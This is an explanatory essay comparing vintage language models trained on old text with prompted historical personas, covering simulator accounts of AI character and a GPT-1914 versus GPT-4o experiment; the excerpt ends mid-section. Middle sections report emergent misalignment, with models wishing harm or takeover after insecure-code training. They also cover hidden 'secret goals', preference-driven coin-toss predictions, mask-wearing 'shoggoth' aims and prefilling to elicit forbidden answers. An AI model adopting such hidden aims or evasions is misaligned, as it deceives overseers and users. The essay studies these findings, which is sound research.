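# Data-restricted models and prompted personas as instruments for studying character

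## What data-restricted models and prompted personas are

A data-restricted model is a language model whose developers deliberately left certain knowledge out of its training data, most often everything written after some date. A prompted persona is a character that an ordinary model plays by following instructions in its input. Researchers use both to get answers from a speaker who lacks some piece of knowledge, such as a Londoner of 1913 who has never heard of the First World War. The two methods produce that ignorance differently, and comparing them is one way to find out how firmly a language model holds any character it shows.

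When asked whether a second world war was coming, Talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931, answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. The answer also warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe. Some text about the Second World War slipped past the developers' filters, so the data restriction is imperfect. By contrast, a present-day model playing a person of 1930 has been trained on countless accounts of that war and must write as someone who has read none of them. Its later knowledge can show in the output. When Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, had modern models write as if from 1914, some of the output contained disclaimers like "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which nobody in 1914 had reason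 to write.

### Training and prompting

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the training software feeds the model text, compares its prediction at each point with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Everything the model retains from pretraining is stored in its weights, and it has no copy of the text to consult afterwards. Largely the same weights store what it retains about the Treaty of Versailles and about how newspapers begin an obituary.

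Pretraining produces a base model, which mostly just continues text. If given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training turns the base model into something people can talk to. Developers train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses (instruction tuning). They often add reinforcement learning, in which a human or another model scores the responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The assistant character of a commercial chatbot, helpful and even-tempered by default, comes from this stage.

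Instruction tuning is awkward for a model of the past. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out that instruction data normally comes from human annotators or a leading modern model, and that either would bring back the modern perspective the developers had worked to exclude.

A system prompt, by contrast, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is text that a developer or researcher places ahead of the conversation, and the model processes it before anything the user writes. Post-training teaches models to treat this text as instructions that apply throughout the conversation. In one experiment, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a system prompt that described the task as completing passages from early twentieth-century books, gave 1913 as the publication date, and went on: "Continue this passage in the same style, for at least 200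 words." If the researcher deletes the prompt, the next conversation begins from exactly the same model as before.

### Character as something one can measure

A model's character is the set of dispositions, values and manner that it shows across many different situations. To measure it, pick a trait, such as piety or a readiness to flatter, and a way of scoring an answer *y* for that trait, T(*y*), between 0 and 1. For a given situation *x*, the average score over many sampled answers is

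m(*x*) = E[T(*y*) | *x*].

The trait belongs to the model's character to the extent that m(*x*) stays roughly constant as *x* varies widely across topics, users and stages of a conversation, with and without somebody arguing the other way. A high score in a single situation is weak evidence, because the situation may have produced it. A further measurement is how *firmly* the model holds the trait, meaning how much instruction, how many turns of conversation or how much additional training it takes to change m.

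Leaving data out does not by itself produce a character in this sense. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports tests that its author, a historian, ran on Talkie before its release. When 100 separate instances were asked what year it was, the median answer was around 1860, some seventy years before the end of the training data. Asked for the current US president, Talkie once gave Herbert Hoover and another time James Buchanan, with Lincoln expected to succeed him. Its verse shifted towards the style of the 1920s or the eighteenth century depending on how the request was worded. Repeating one question a hundred times is not yet a test of character, because the situation stays the same, but the answers show that a model with no knowledge of the later twentieth century may still not settle on a particular earlier moment.

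According to the same essay, much of the consistency Talkie has in conversation comes from post-training. The developers post-trained it on etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, so the chat version sounds late Victorian, even though the base model has plenty of the 1920s in it. A data-restricted model therefore has a post-trained manner and is sensitive to prompts, as a modern model is, but it differs in its pretraining data.

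### The formal difference

Write D for all the text available to a developer, D₁₉₁₃ for the part of it written up to 1913, and θ(D) for the weights that result from training on D. Let *s* be a system prompt that asks for a person of 1913, and *x* the question. The prompted persona is the distribution

P(*y* | *s*, *x*) under weights θ(D),

and the data-restricted model is the distribution

P(*y* | *x*) under weights θ(D₁₉₁₃).

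In the first expression, 1913 is one of the conditions to the right of the bar, while in the second it is part of the weights. Conditioning changes how probable different answers are, but the model still computes them with weights trained partly on text about the Somme and the Treaty of Versailles. A prompt therefore hides knowledge without removing it, and with a different *s* the same weights will give the date of the Armistice.

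In principle, a model's exposure to later text may not matter. Given solid evidence that a document dates from 1913, an ideal predictor of all text would assign it the probabilities proper to documents of 1913, and whatever else it had learned would not affect them. In a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans suggested a similar design, which is to train a model on everything, with a clear date on every document, and then prompt it with a date. He called such a model compartmentalized and did not count it as a true model of the past, because later text might still contaminate its answers.

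Ordinary models are further from the ideal, and the reason has partly to do with what a persona prompt is evidence *of*. Sum over the kinds of document *k* that the text so far might belong to:

P(*y* | *s*, *x*) = Σₖ P(*k* | *s*, *x*) · P(*y* | *k*, *s*, *x*).

An instruction to speak as a person living in 1913 hardly ever occurs in documents from 1913. It usually appears in historical fiction, classroom exercises and games, all written by people who knew what happened in 1914. So most of the weight in the sum plausibly falls on modern imitations of the period, and a better predictor would only reproduce those imitations more faithfully. Post-training then also pulls the model towards the assistant character. The historian who tested Talkie says of a modern chatbot playing Lincoln that "underneath the top hat it remains a 2026 chatbot". This is an argument, and only experiments can show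 how far it holds for any given model.

The nearest measurements of what later text adds come from finance, where researchers worry about lookahead bias. A model that "forecasts" the stock market of 2020 may have read about it. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures recall by adding up the probability that a model gives to a firm's shares having gone up or down, when its answer can only draw on associations from training. Recall was patchy for Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta. In the part of the study on earnings calls (the conferences at which firms discuss their results), 96.3% of cases before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data is meant to end, scored below 0.2. A small share of cases showed confident recall, and that share disappeared after the cutoff.

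*DatedGPT* (2026) compares models within the same family, some trained only on text from before the period they had to forecast and others on text that extended past it. For the paper's own instruction-tuned models, training on later text raised the return on the forecasts from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent), and the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 3.20 to 3.65. Two other sets of models in the comparison also gained. However, *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) cites work on another family, ChronoBERT, that found no benefit from future information in what its developers considered their cleanest test. The *DatedGPT* comparison also did not involve a persona. It shows that knowledge in the weights can change an answer when nothing tells the model to set that knowledge aside, but it does not test how well such an instruction would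 work.

### Fine-tuning and unlearning

Some methods fall between prompting and restricted training because they change the weights but start from θ(D). Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of texts, for example a few hundred passages from the 1910s. The result is θ(D) + Δ, where Δ is the change the new texts cause. Some versions keep the original weights frozen and train only a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter; *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* describes a project that fits an adapter to the text published before each decision date. Fine-tuning makes period answers more probable without a prompt, which should make them more durable than a persona's. But it includes no step that finds and deletes what the model learned about later decades.

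Unlearning tries to do this. The developer chooses Δ so that the model can no longer produce some target knowledge. Underwood and colleagues doubt that this would be any easier than training from scratch when the target is "not a single fact but a whole social context". Their doubt is reasonable because a tester can list the questions that would reveal whether a model still knows a single fact, but not all the questions that would reveal knowledge of the twentieth century.

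Researchers have also tried to supplement the prompt. At a workshop in Zurich, Cheng, Kranz and Ahnert presented a system that combines historical texts with prompts assigning the model an identity in time, then checks the output for anachronisms. Such checks can catch an answer that mentions radar, but it is much harder for them to catch one whose facts fit the period but whose attitude comes from forty years later.

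Cost explains the interest in all these halfway methods. A prompt is nearly free, while Evans put the price of training a state-of-the-art model at more than $200 million. An ordinary training run at that scale might also need 50 trillion words, far more than survives from any earlier century.

### Where the idea came from

The term "vintage" for models of this kind comes from Evans. *Vintage Large Language Models* defines them as models trained on text, and possibly images, up to a particular date, such as 2019, 1900 or 200 AD. His main motive was to test prediction. A model trained on data up to 2019 can forecast the pandemic year, and researchers can grade the forecast immediately. A model trained on data up to 1600 could try to reinvent probability theory. His secondary motive, a humanistic one, was conversation with the past. Evans acknowledged that leakage could never reach zero, because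 what people preserve from the past depends on what later people cared about, but he thought a very low level was attainable and good enough.

Psychologists came to a similar idea while working on a different problem, how to study people who are no longer alive to take part in experiments. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed training models on the writings of past societies and giving them the surveys and economic games that living participants take. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes their hope that "responses from these faux individuals can reflect the psychology of past societies". Michael Varnum, a social psychologist at Arizona State University, explained the reasoning in a Scientific American interview, *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone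 Cultures?*. Simulated participants had reproduced the results of 70 large survey experiments with a correlation of about 0.9. If models built from modern writing can stand in for modern people, models built from Roman writing might do the same for Romans.

Going from simulating modern people to simulating Romans is a big step, because researchers could check the modern simulations against living respondents and can't do that for Rome. Varnum himself conceded that surviving texts come mostly from the educated and the elite. He suggested correcting for this with what psychologists know about social class today, which assumes that class affected Roman minds roughly as it affects ours. In a later paper, the literary scholar Ted Underwood and his co-authors raise the deeper objection that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds of the people who wrote them.

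In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth of the University of Zurich make the most direct argument against role-play. They argue that modern models are basically flawed for historical work because "they cannot forget". They compare such a model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot un-know the Holocaust, and argue that no prompt can fully remove the hindsight. Building on the proposal of Varnum and colleagues, they trained Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026). Both pretraining and fine-tuning use only text from before the cutoff. The models are named after the nineteenth-century historian Leopold von Ranke, who wanted to show the past "how it actually was".

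The Zurich argument is hard to dispute on its narrow point, since a prompt does not change the weights. Göttlich and colleagues go further and say that their models "more reliably reproduce period-specific beliefs, uncertainties, and normative judgments". That is an empirical claim about answers, and their article gives no figures for it. A comparison is needed to establish whether knowledge that stays in the weights also appears in the answers, how often, and in what form.

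If Ranke-4B and a large commercial model answer differently, the cause may be the cutoff, but it may equally be the difference in size, quantity of text or post-training. To address part of this problem, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, built a matched twin of Talkie with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained it on the modern web. They also give a reason why such comparisons bear on character. Modern models all learned from the web, directly or through the output of other models, so a disposition they all share could be a property of language models in general or a result of that common source. Telling which requires a model trained on something else.

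### Knowledge, style and values

Anachronism leakage is the appearance of later knowledge, style or values in answers that should be free of them. Suppose a researcher asks both instruments to answer, as of 1913, whether women should have the vote. An answer that mentions the American constitutional amendment of 1920 leaks later knowledge. An answer with no later facts may still leak later style if it has brisk paragraphs and a balanced list of considerations. An answer in flawless Edwardian prose could still leak later values by treating the matter as obviously settled, which few people did at the time.

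Knowledge, style and values call for different tests. Knowledge is the simplest to test, because an event has a date and a model either produces details of it or does not. For style, researchers can train a separate model to estimate when a passage was written, then check whether its estimates for generated text match those for real text of the period. Values are the hardest, partly because no period had only one set. People in 1913 disagreed about the vote, so a model's answers have to be compared with the views of a particular kind of speaker or with a range of opinion. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a description of the source with its questions, such as an American fashion writer of the 1870s, and scores the substance of an answer separately from its style.

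The separation also matters for what a result can show about character, which includes manner and values but not knowledge. A persona that lets slip the date of the Armistice has made a factual error, but may have kept its voice and opinions throughout. A persona that gets its facts right but slips in manner or values is more troublesome, because the error is much harder to spot. Luo and colleagues traced leaked facts in their 1913 model to the volumes that had brought them into the training data, but they had no comparable method for social values from after 1913. To find those, someone has to think of the right question and then judge the reply.

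## Simulator accounts of character and what they predict

A theory of where personas come from makes it easier to decide what to ask them. The leading theory, the simulator account, is that a language model can simulate all sorts of people because it learns to predict text by all sorts of people, and that the helpful assistant of a commercial chatbot is one of these characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the most developed version in *The Persona Selection Model*, but they don't claim the idea is original, since others had argued much the same since 2022. Proponents disagree about what, if anything, is behind the character.

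### Simulator and simulacrum

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a model trained purely to predict text is a simulator, and called the characters and things that appear in its text simulacra. Janus distinguished simulators from the kinds of advanced AI that theorists had usually pictured, which were agents with goals of their own or servants, such as oracles that answer questions and genies that carry out orders. Janus compared a simulator to the laws of physics, which govern both a person who wants lunch and a rock that wants nothing. Nobody attributes the person's wish for lunch to those laws. Similarly, GPT-3 could continue a story about a smuggler by planning routes and bribes, or continue one about the customs officer pursuing him, but the plans belong to the characters rather than the model.

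From this, Janus argued more generally that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any aims and any level of skill up to the model's own. Several simulacra can share a scene, but each lasts only as long as the text supports it, so they all disappear when the scene changes.

Janus's defenders say the simulation happens in the sampling. The text so far is the state, the network supplies probabilities for the next token, and adding a sampled token gives the next state. The claim is easy to misread as meaning that the network contains a miniature world and runs it forward.

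Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, objected that predicting someone is a different task from imitating them. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the page started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model predicting the page from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, which is very hard. A perfect predictor would thus need abilities that the people who wrote its training text lacked, and it would not necessarily work as they did. This seems right, and it means that we can't infer human-like thinking from human-sounding output. It is a weaker objection to the simulator account of *character*, because even a predictor that works nothing like a human has to reproduce the people in its data to predict them well. The account has a more basic problem that is harder to answer. Which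 characters a training process produces is an empirical question, and calling the model a simulator does not settle it, especially if developers kept training the model after pretraining.

### The part and the player

In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds recast the idea in terms of role play, with the chatbot playing a character. On their account, when a chatbot states a falsehood or says it is afraid, an observer should describe the character before attributing deceit or fear to the system. The observer can still use ordinary psychological words, because they apply to the character.

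Describing a model's character as a part it plays, however, raises the question of who is playing it. In the dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Doomimir likens the language model to an alien actress. He argues that the AI is not the character it plays, just as being able to predict the conversation in a bar doesn't make anyone drunk. His opponent, Simplicia, asks why the same analogy would not lead to a false conclusion about modular arithmetic. Her point is a good one, because a network that reliably predicts the answers to sums is, for all practical purposes, doing sums. So for some traits, playing the part well enough amounts to having the trait. That is probably true of politeness and not true of drunkenness, while honesty is a harder case.

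Marks and colleagues distinguish faithful actors from unfaithful ones. A faithful actor sets its own aims aside while in character, so anyone who understands the character can ignore the actor. An unfaithful actor pursues its own aims through the character, like someone playing Hamlet who uses the role to argue for higher actors' wages. The two would perform identically most of the time, so a transcript of ordinary conversation is poor evidence for either, which is a problem for the role-play account.

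### A character with little written for it

In 2021, Askell and colleagues turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations, each showing a helpful "Assistant", before the user's question. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) asked who this Assistant was supposed to be. The training text contained robots from novels and real people at help desks, but no conversational AI of this kind, because none existed yet. The samples showed the Assistant's manner but very little else about it, so a model continuing them had to make up the rest of the character.

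Telling the model that the Assistant is a language model does not help much to define the Assistant's character. A language model produces whatever its current character would say, which is what the description needs to specify. Good answers during post-training do not settle which character the developers have ended up with either, because many characters, including some nasty ones, would have given the same courteous answers. If so, other text about AI might influence which character the model adopts. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that he basically agreed with the whole essay except this last point, that discussing possible future alignment problems has a substantial effect.

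Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, answered that people are more like this than they care to admit. An improvising actor speaks as several characters through one body, and so does anyone who switches dialect between home and work. One may reply that human characters develop around hunger, fear and the need for company, which limit the stories a person can live by, and that a language model has no such drives. That seems right for a base model, but it is less clear whether post-training supplies a substitute.

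The essay's description may also be out of date. Pretraining data now includes text about earlier chatbots, so a new model has plenty of assistants to draw on, and Anthropic publishes a long "constitution" describing the character it wants Claude to have. More material does not necessarily make the character more consistent. In April 2026 nostalgebraist, writing from outside the AI laboratories, offered "some subjective observations" that assistant personas seemed increasingly incoherent. Two months earlier Marks and colleagues, writing from inside one, had also given an impression. They had seen no sign during 2025 that thinking of the assistant as a character had become a worse guide to its behaviour, even though developers greatly expanded post-training that year.

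### Post-training as selection

According to the persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about that character. Training on a response *y* to an input *x* should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say *y* in response to *x*, in all situations, including ones unrelated to the example.

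This explains a result that surprised many people. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and the models then expressed wishes to harm humans or take over the world. A person who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's program is more likely than most to be malicious, even though insecure code has no logical connection to world domination. When other researchers changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, training on essentially the same responses no longer had the broad effect, because supplying insecure code on request isn't a sign of malice. This contrast is the best behavioural evidence for this account, since the code stays the same and only its implication about the writer changes.

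A model can learn how a character behaves from descriptions, without examples. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model answered in German when told to answer as Pangolin, although its training data included no demonstrations of Pangolin doing so.

There is also evidence from inside the networks. Wang and colleagues looked for features that became more active in GPT-4o after it was trained on insecure code or similar data. The feature that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Turning it up strengthened the behaviour, and turning it down suppressed it. So the training seems to have drawn on a representation of such characters that GPT-4o had already learned in pretraining.

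Other items on the list are weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, refers to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and another Claude model, running a vending business, told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer. These slips suggest human source material. But developers also train models to have a human manner, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short public summary, acknowledges "some truth" in that explanation. In another demonstration, the researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, ending with "my secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips. Developers don't train chatbots to want paperclips, but paperclips are the stock example in stories of AI catastrophe. The test therefore shows that the model drew on those stories for a villain, although the researchers' wording had strongly invited one.

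The most serious evidence against a pure selection view comes from Marks and colleagues themselves. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written in the user's voice, that said a coin toss would decide whether its task was to solve a harmless probability problem (heads) or write a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the post-trained model consistently favoured the side that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. A pure predictor that plays the Assistant only in the Assistant's turns should not do this, because the model was completing the user's message and a coin has no preferences. Post-training had therefore also changed how the model predicted text outside those turns.

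How much this matters depends on how far one takes the theory, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of positions. At one end is the "shoggoth", named after a fictional alien monster, in which the network has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the network has no aims, like an operating system or a simulation engine, and all goal-directed behaviour comes from the character it runs. Between these is the "router", a crude mechanism learned in post-training that selects which character speaks. A router trained to keep users engaged might switch characters until one held the user's attention, and the system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters had that goal.

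The operating-system view explains the coin result as the Assistant's traits leaking into other text, while the shoggoth view explains it as evidence that the network itself has acquired preferences. Both explanations fit, which is a weakness of the whole framework. Marks and colleagues likewise attribute a model's stranger mistakes, such as holding that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to a simulator of limited ability portraying the Assistant as well as it can. They may well be right, but a theory that can explain both leaked traits and flawed simulation needs predictions that could prove false.

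### Yudkowsky on the talker and the doer

In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, published in September 2026, Yudkowsky argued against the assumption that one character is in charge of an AI. A security incident that July involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face prompted the essay, but he had already formed the view from using Fable 5 and Sol 5.6, the frontier models then on sale. The part of the AI that talks to the user seems eager to obey and apologizes when it has not obeyed, but it did not appear to him to control the part that writes code or prose.

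Yudkowsky compares a chatbot's friendly voice to Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941. Schulenburg passed on Berlin's reassurances, probably believing them, and learned of the invasion of the Soviet Union only hours before it began. His goodwill was real, but anyone who judged Germany's intentions by it would have been wrong. Yudkowsky suggests that the chatbot's voice may likewise be quite sincere but badly informed about what the rest of the system is doing.

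Yudkowsky's argument relies on an analogy and on one person's experience with two products, which is weak support for a claim about how the networks are organized. Still, it challenges an important claim by Marks and colleagues, that understanding the Assistant's psychology helps to predict what it will do in new situations. If Yudkowsky is right, it helps to predict only what the Assistant will *say*. A defender of the simulator account could accept the observation and keep the theory, since a long programming task looks very different from a chat, and a different context may select a different character. But the defender would then have to give up the idea that there is a single Assistant.

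His distinction between the talker and the doer also applies to historical personas, where the prose a model writes counts as the doer's behavior. A modern model that promises to stay in 1913, apologizes for mentioning the Armistice and then mentions it again would be behaving as he describes. A researcher who only asked such a model about its commitment to the role would learn what it says about itself, but not whether it stays in the role.

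### Authors as a mixture

Apart from the shoggoth, most of these accounts share the sum used earlier for kinds of document, with possible authors *a*, real or invented, in place of the documents:

P(text | prompt) = Σₐ P(*a* | prompt) · P(text | *a*),

where the last factor is the probability that author *a*, having written the prompt, would go on in this way. The model does not need to contain a list of authors. It only needs to predict as if it had weighed them up.

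Take the prompt "I am a doctor in 1876". All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 95% of the documents that open like this are modern fiction, and 5% are by actual doctors of 1876, who seldom had reason to announce the year in that way. Suppose also that the modern novelist brings in leeches 40% of the time and the real doctor 5% of the time. The model should then mention leeches with probability

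0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.38,

more than seven times the rate of the real doctor. Nothing has gone wrong with the prediction.

If a page of genuine case notes precedes the request, and that page is 60 times as probable from the doctor as from the novelist, the odds on the doctor rise from 1:19 to 60:19, a probability of about 76%, and the chance of leeches drops to 13%. But the model's output becomes part of the prompt for the next sentence, so a single unlucky sample can make a persona slide into pastiche. Leeches are eight times as probable from the novelist, so if they do appear, the doctor's probability falls back to about 28% and more leeches become likely.

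For a vintage model trained on text up to 1876, the modern novelist has no weight under any prompt. The remaining candidates include comic novelists of the period as well as doctors. If those novelists have 30% of the weight and choose leeches 15% of the time, the overall probability of leeches is 8%. So the vintage model can caricature doctors too, but only as people of 1876 caricatured their own. The mixture may also explain why Talkie gave answers around 1860 when asked for the year, since nothing in the question fixes a date and the weight would spread over authors from many decades.

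The formula leaves out how well the model has learned each author. P(text | *a*) is an estimate, so a small model trained on a limited stock of old books may select the right doctor but imitate him badly, while a large modern model may imitate the wrong author very well. Judges who score overall quality will mix up these two kinds of failure.

Post-training fits the same scheme if one treats it as further evidence about the author. In a common form of reinforcement learning, training maximizes a score *r*(*y*) minus a penalty for straying from the original model, weighted by a number β. The best possible solution is

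P′(*y*) ∝ P(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β).

With β = 1, this has the form of an ordinary Bayesian update with exp(*r*) as the evidence. Janus pointed out that developers use far smaller values, such as 0.001, and that using 0.001 amounts to counting the same evidence a thousand times. If one response scores 0.01 higher than another, a β of 1 raises its probability relative to the other by about 1%, while a β of 0.001 multiplies that relative probability by about 22,000. Actual training stops long before the ideal solution, but "selection" this strong may still produce something unlike any author in the original mixture.

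### Predictions for the eight cases

If the simulator account is right, a prompted persona should caricature its period, overproducing what later writers associate with it and underproducing what people of the time took for granted. A more capable modern model should do this too, whereas someone who thinks of a persona as a capable system following instructions would expect the gap between persona and period to close as models improve. Supplying real period text should help more than describing the period. If frontier models given only an instruction matched the real distribution of views and style, that would count against the simulator account. *Chronologic* has the most directly relevant measurements.

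Prompted personas should also tend to drift back towards the assistant character, but only if post-training has given that character so much weight in any chat that a few modern-sounding turns from the user are enough to restore it. Without that assumption, the mixture account implies that a persona could just as easily become more firmly established, because each reply in character is further evidence for that character. Marks and colleagues note that models can go to great lengths to stay consistent with how a reply began, which is why people can sometimes get a forbidden answer by writing its first few words themselves. Some kinds of conversation might also move a model away from the assistant character. Lu and colleagues, who track that character through a model's internal activations, found that emotional exchanges could do this.

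A vintage model should have no assistant character until post-training builds one, since its data contain no chatbots. Its base version should continue letters and sermons. After post-training, its manner should come from whatever material its developers used, as Talkie's apparently came from etiquette manuals. The prediction would fail if a vintage base model with no modern text in its training data were even-tempered, eager to help and prone to balanced lists. That would support the rival idea that competent conversation converges on the assistant's manner.

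A small amount of training should be able to select a different character if that character is already in the model's repertoire. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a character starts with one chance in 10,000 and is twice as likely as the Assistant to produce each training example. After 20 independent examples, the odds have grown by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million, to roughly 105 to 1 in its favour. Real examples overlap and real training takes small steps, so the number 20 is only illustrative. More strikingly, a few narrow examples should bring the whole character with them, as when training on archaic bird names leads a model to state that the United States has 38 states. Biddulph (2026), in *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI*, uses the same reasoning to propose that "a bit of extra training" could turn a pretrained model into a robust simulation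 of one particular person.

The main rival view is that post-training creates a new, real and lasting character that belongs to the network. If so, the Assistant's values should persist under role-play, appear in text that is not the Assistant's, and survive modest retraining. The coin experiment supports this view, as does the finding that post-trained Claude models drop the subject when given a bare, unfinished recipe for anthrax with no conversation around it. However, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued as if the words were part of a programming file, so the Assistant is at least sometimes absent outside the conversation. Comparisons of networks before and after post-training are also mixed. Minder and colleagues found features that exist only after post-training, many of them tied to behaviour such as refusing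 requests, but these made up less than 1% of the total.

The way a character fails distinguishes these views better than its durability does. A character selected with overwhelming evidence would be very hard to dislodge, but a newly created one might be fragile, so durability alone can't settle the question. If post-training selects a character, a model pushed out of it should shift to another recognizable one, such as a villain or a Victorian. If post-training creates a character, that character might weaken gradually without another replacing it, or the model might keep its values while its voice changes.

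The two views also differ on what happens when a model denies knowing something. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no character says anything false. The denial would be the same in both cases, but follow-up questions should distinguish them, because Bob should be equally ignorant of everything else since 2020, while a lying Alice should still be able to discuss other events up to 2025.

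## GPT-1914 and GPT-4o: the first direct comparison

In May 2025, Underwood and colleagues compared GPT-1914, a small model they had trained only on old books, with GPT-4o, which they prompted to imitate the style of such books. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o several times, so the results are more useful for understanding the two methods than for judging current products.

The researchers had a practical reason to compare GPT-1914 and GPT-4o. Historians suspect, for example, that novels about the "New Woman" changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century, but they cannot observe the period without those novels. With a good enough model of the period's writing, they could train one version with the novels and one without, then compare the answers. An ordinary history department could afford this only if a prompt or light fine-tuning could replace pretraining.

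### Continuing a page from 1913

GPT-1914 has 774 million parameters and the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The researchers trained it on 26.5 billion tokens, all from books published between 1880 and 1914. Training took 90 hours on eight graphics processors, which would have cost about $1,440 at commercial rates. The researchers then had GPT-1914 and GPT-4o continue passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914, which they had kept out of GPT-1914's training data. GPT-4o also received the system prompt about early twentieth-century books, with either one or twenty examples of period prose.

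One passage, from a book on cinematography, ended by introducing "the application of cold light to instantaneous photography". GPT-4o continued that cold light had "revolutionized the approach to capturing images", and moved on to wildlife and candid photography. Its paragraph is coherent but belongs to the wrong century. GPT-1914's paragraph sounds like 1913 and mentions the right equipment, collodion paper and gelatine plates, but its instructions don't make sense. For example, it advised that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least".

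People are poor at dating short passages, so the researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text, to estimate publication dates. The training data was a collection of American English covering 1810 to 2009. The model estimated a year for every passage, which gave a spread of years for each source.

To compare two spreads, the researchers used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Imagine shuffling together equal numbers of authentic passages and imitations, drawing one, and learning only the year the judge gave it. The divergence measures how much that year helps in guessing which pile the passage came from. If P and Q are the two distributions of years and M is their average, then

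JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how poorly M describes P or Q. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when they do not overlap at all. For a sense of scale, suppose a cruder judge sorted passages only into "early" and "late". If it put 80% of the authentic passages in the early group and 80% of the imitations in the late one, the divergence would be 0.28. With 55% in place of 80%, it would be 0.007.

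The divergence from authentic prose was 0.006 for GPT-1914, compared with 0.310 for GPT-4o with one example and 0.350 with twenty. The judge's date estimates for GPT-4o peaked in the twenty-first century, the period most of the model's training data came from.

The simulator account predicts that genuine period text should help, but twenty examples did no better than one. A defender of the account could reply that post-training had made the assistant's way of writing too strong for twenty passages to overcome. Giving the same passages to a modern base model without chat formatting would test that reply, but the experiment did not include one.

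Fine-tuning worked much better by this measure. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, on roughly 2,000 passages from 1905–1914 paired with their real continuations, and the divergence fell to 0.002. That is slightly lower than GPT-1914's figure, possibly because GPT-1914's books went back to 1880 while the fine-tuning passages all came from the target decade. But Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that only estimates dates probably relies on coarse features of style. Such a judge might date an essay on penicillin to the period if it were written in good Edwardian prose.

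### Two tests with human readers

For human readers, the researchers chose 250 harder passages from 1905–1914 on subjects that people now understand quite differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, which then belonged to Germany. Another concerned beri-beri, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus and now attribute to poor nutrition. A 1913 book described a richly coloured sunrise on the moon, since nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. Descriptions of places outside Europe tended to generalize about race.

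For each passage, the researchers wrote a short question that it could answer, then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the questions and passages. They made five versions, each with a different fifth of the questions held out, so that no version answered a question it had trained on. Fine-tuning on about 200 passages cost $29.50. The ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered the same questions.

In one test, three experts each read 120 answers and judged whether a writer in 1914 could plausibly have produced them. In the other, an "intruder test", a new group of experts saw four unlabelled answers to a question, three from models and one from the real source, and tried to pick out the real one.

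| Source of the answer | Share rated plausible | Times picked as the real passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.483 | 6 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.642 | 15 (10%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.800 | 45 (30%) |
| Books of 1905–1914 | not rated | 83 (56%) |

The plausibility ratings worked poorly. After a practice round and some discussion, the raters agreed 79.4% of the time, which sounds better than it is. They accepted answers about twice as often as they rejected them, so two people handing out verdicts at random in those proportions would have agreed more than half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

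κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

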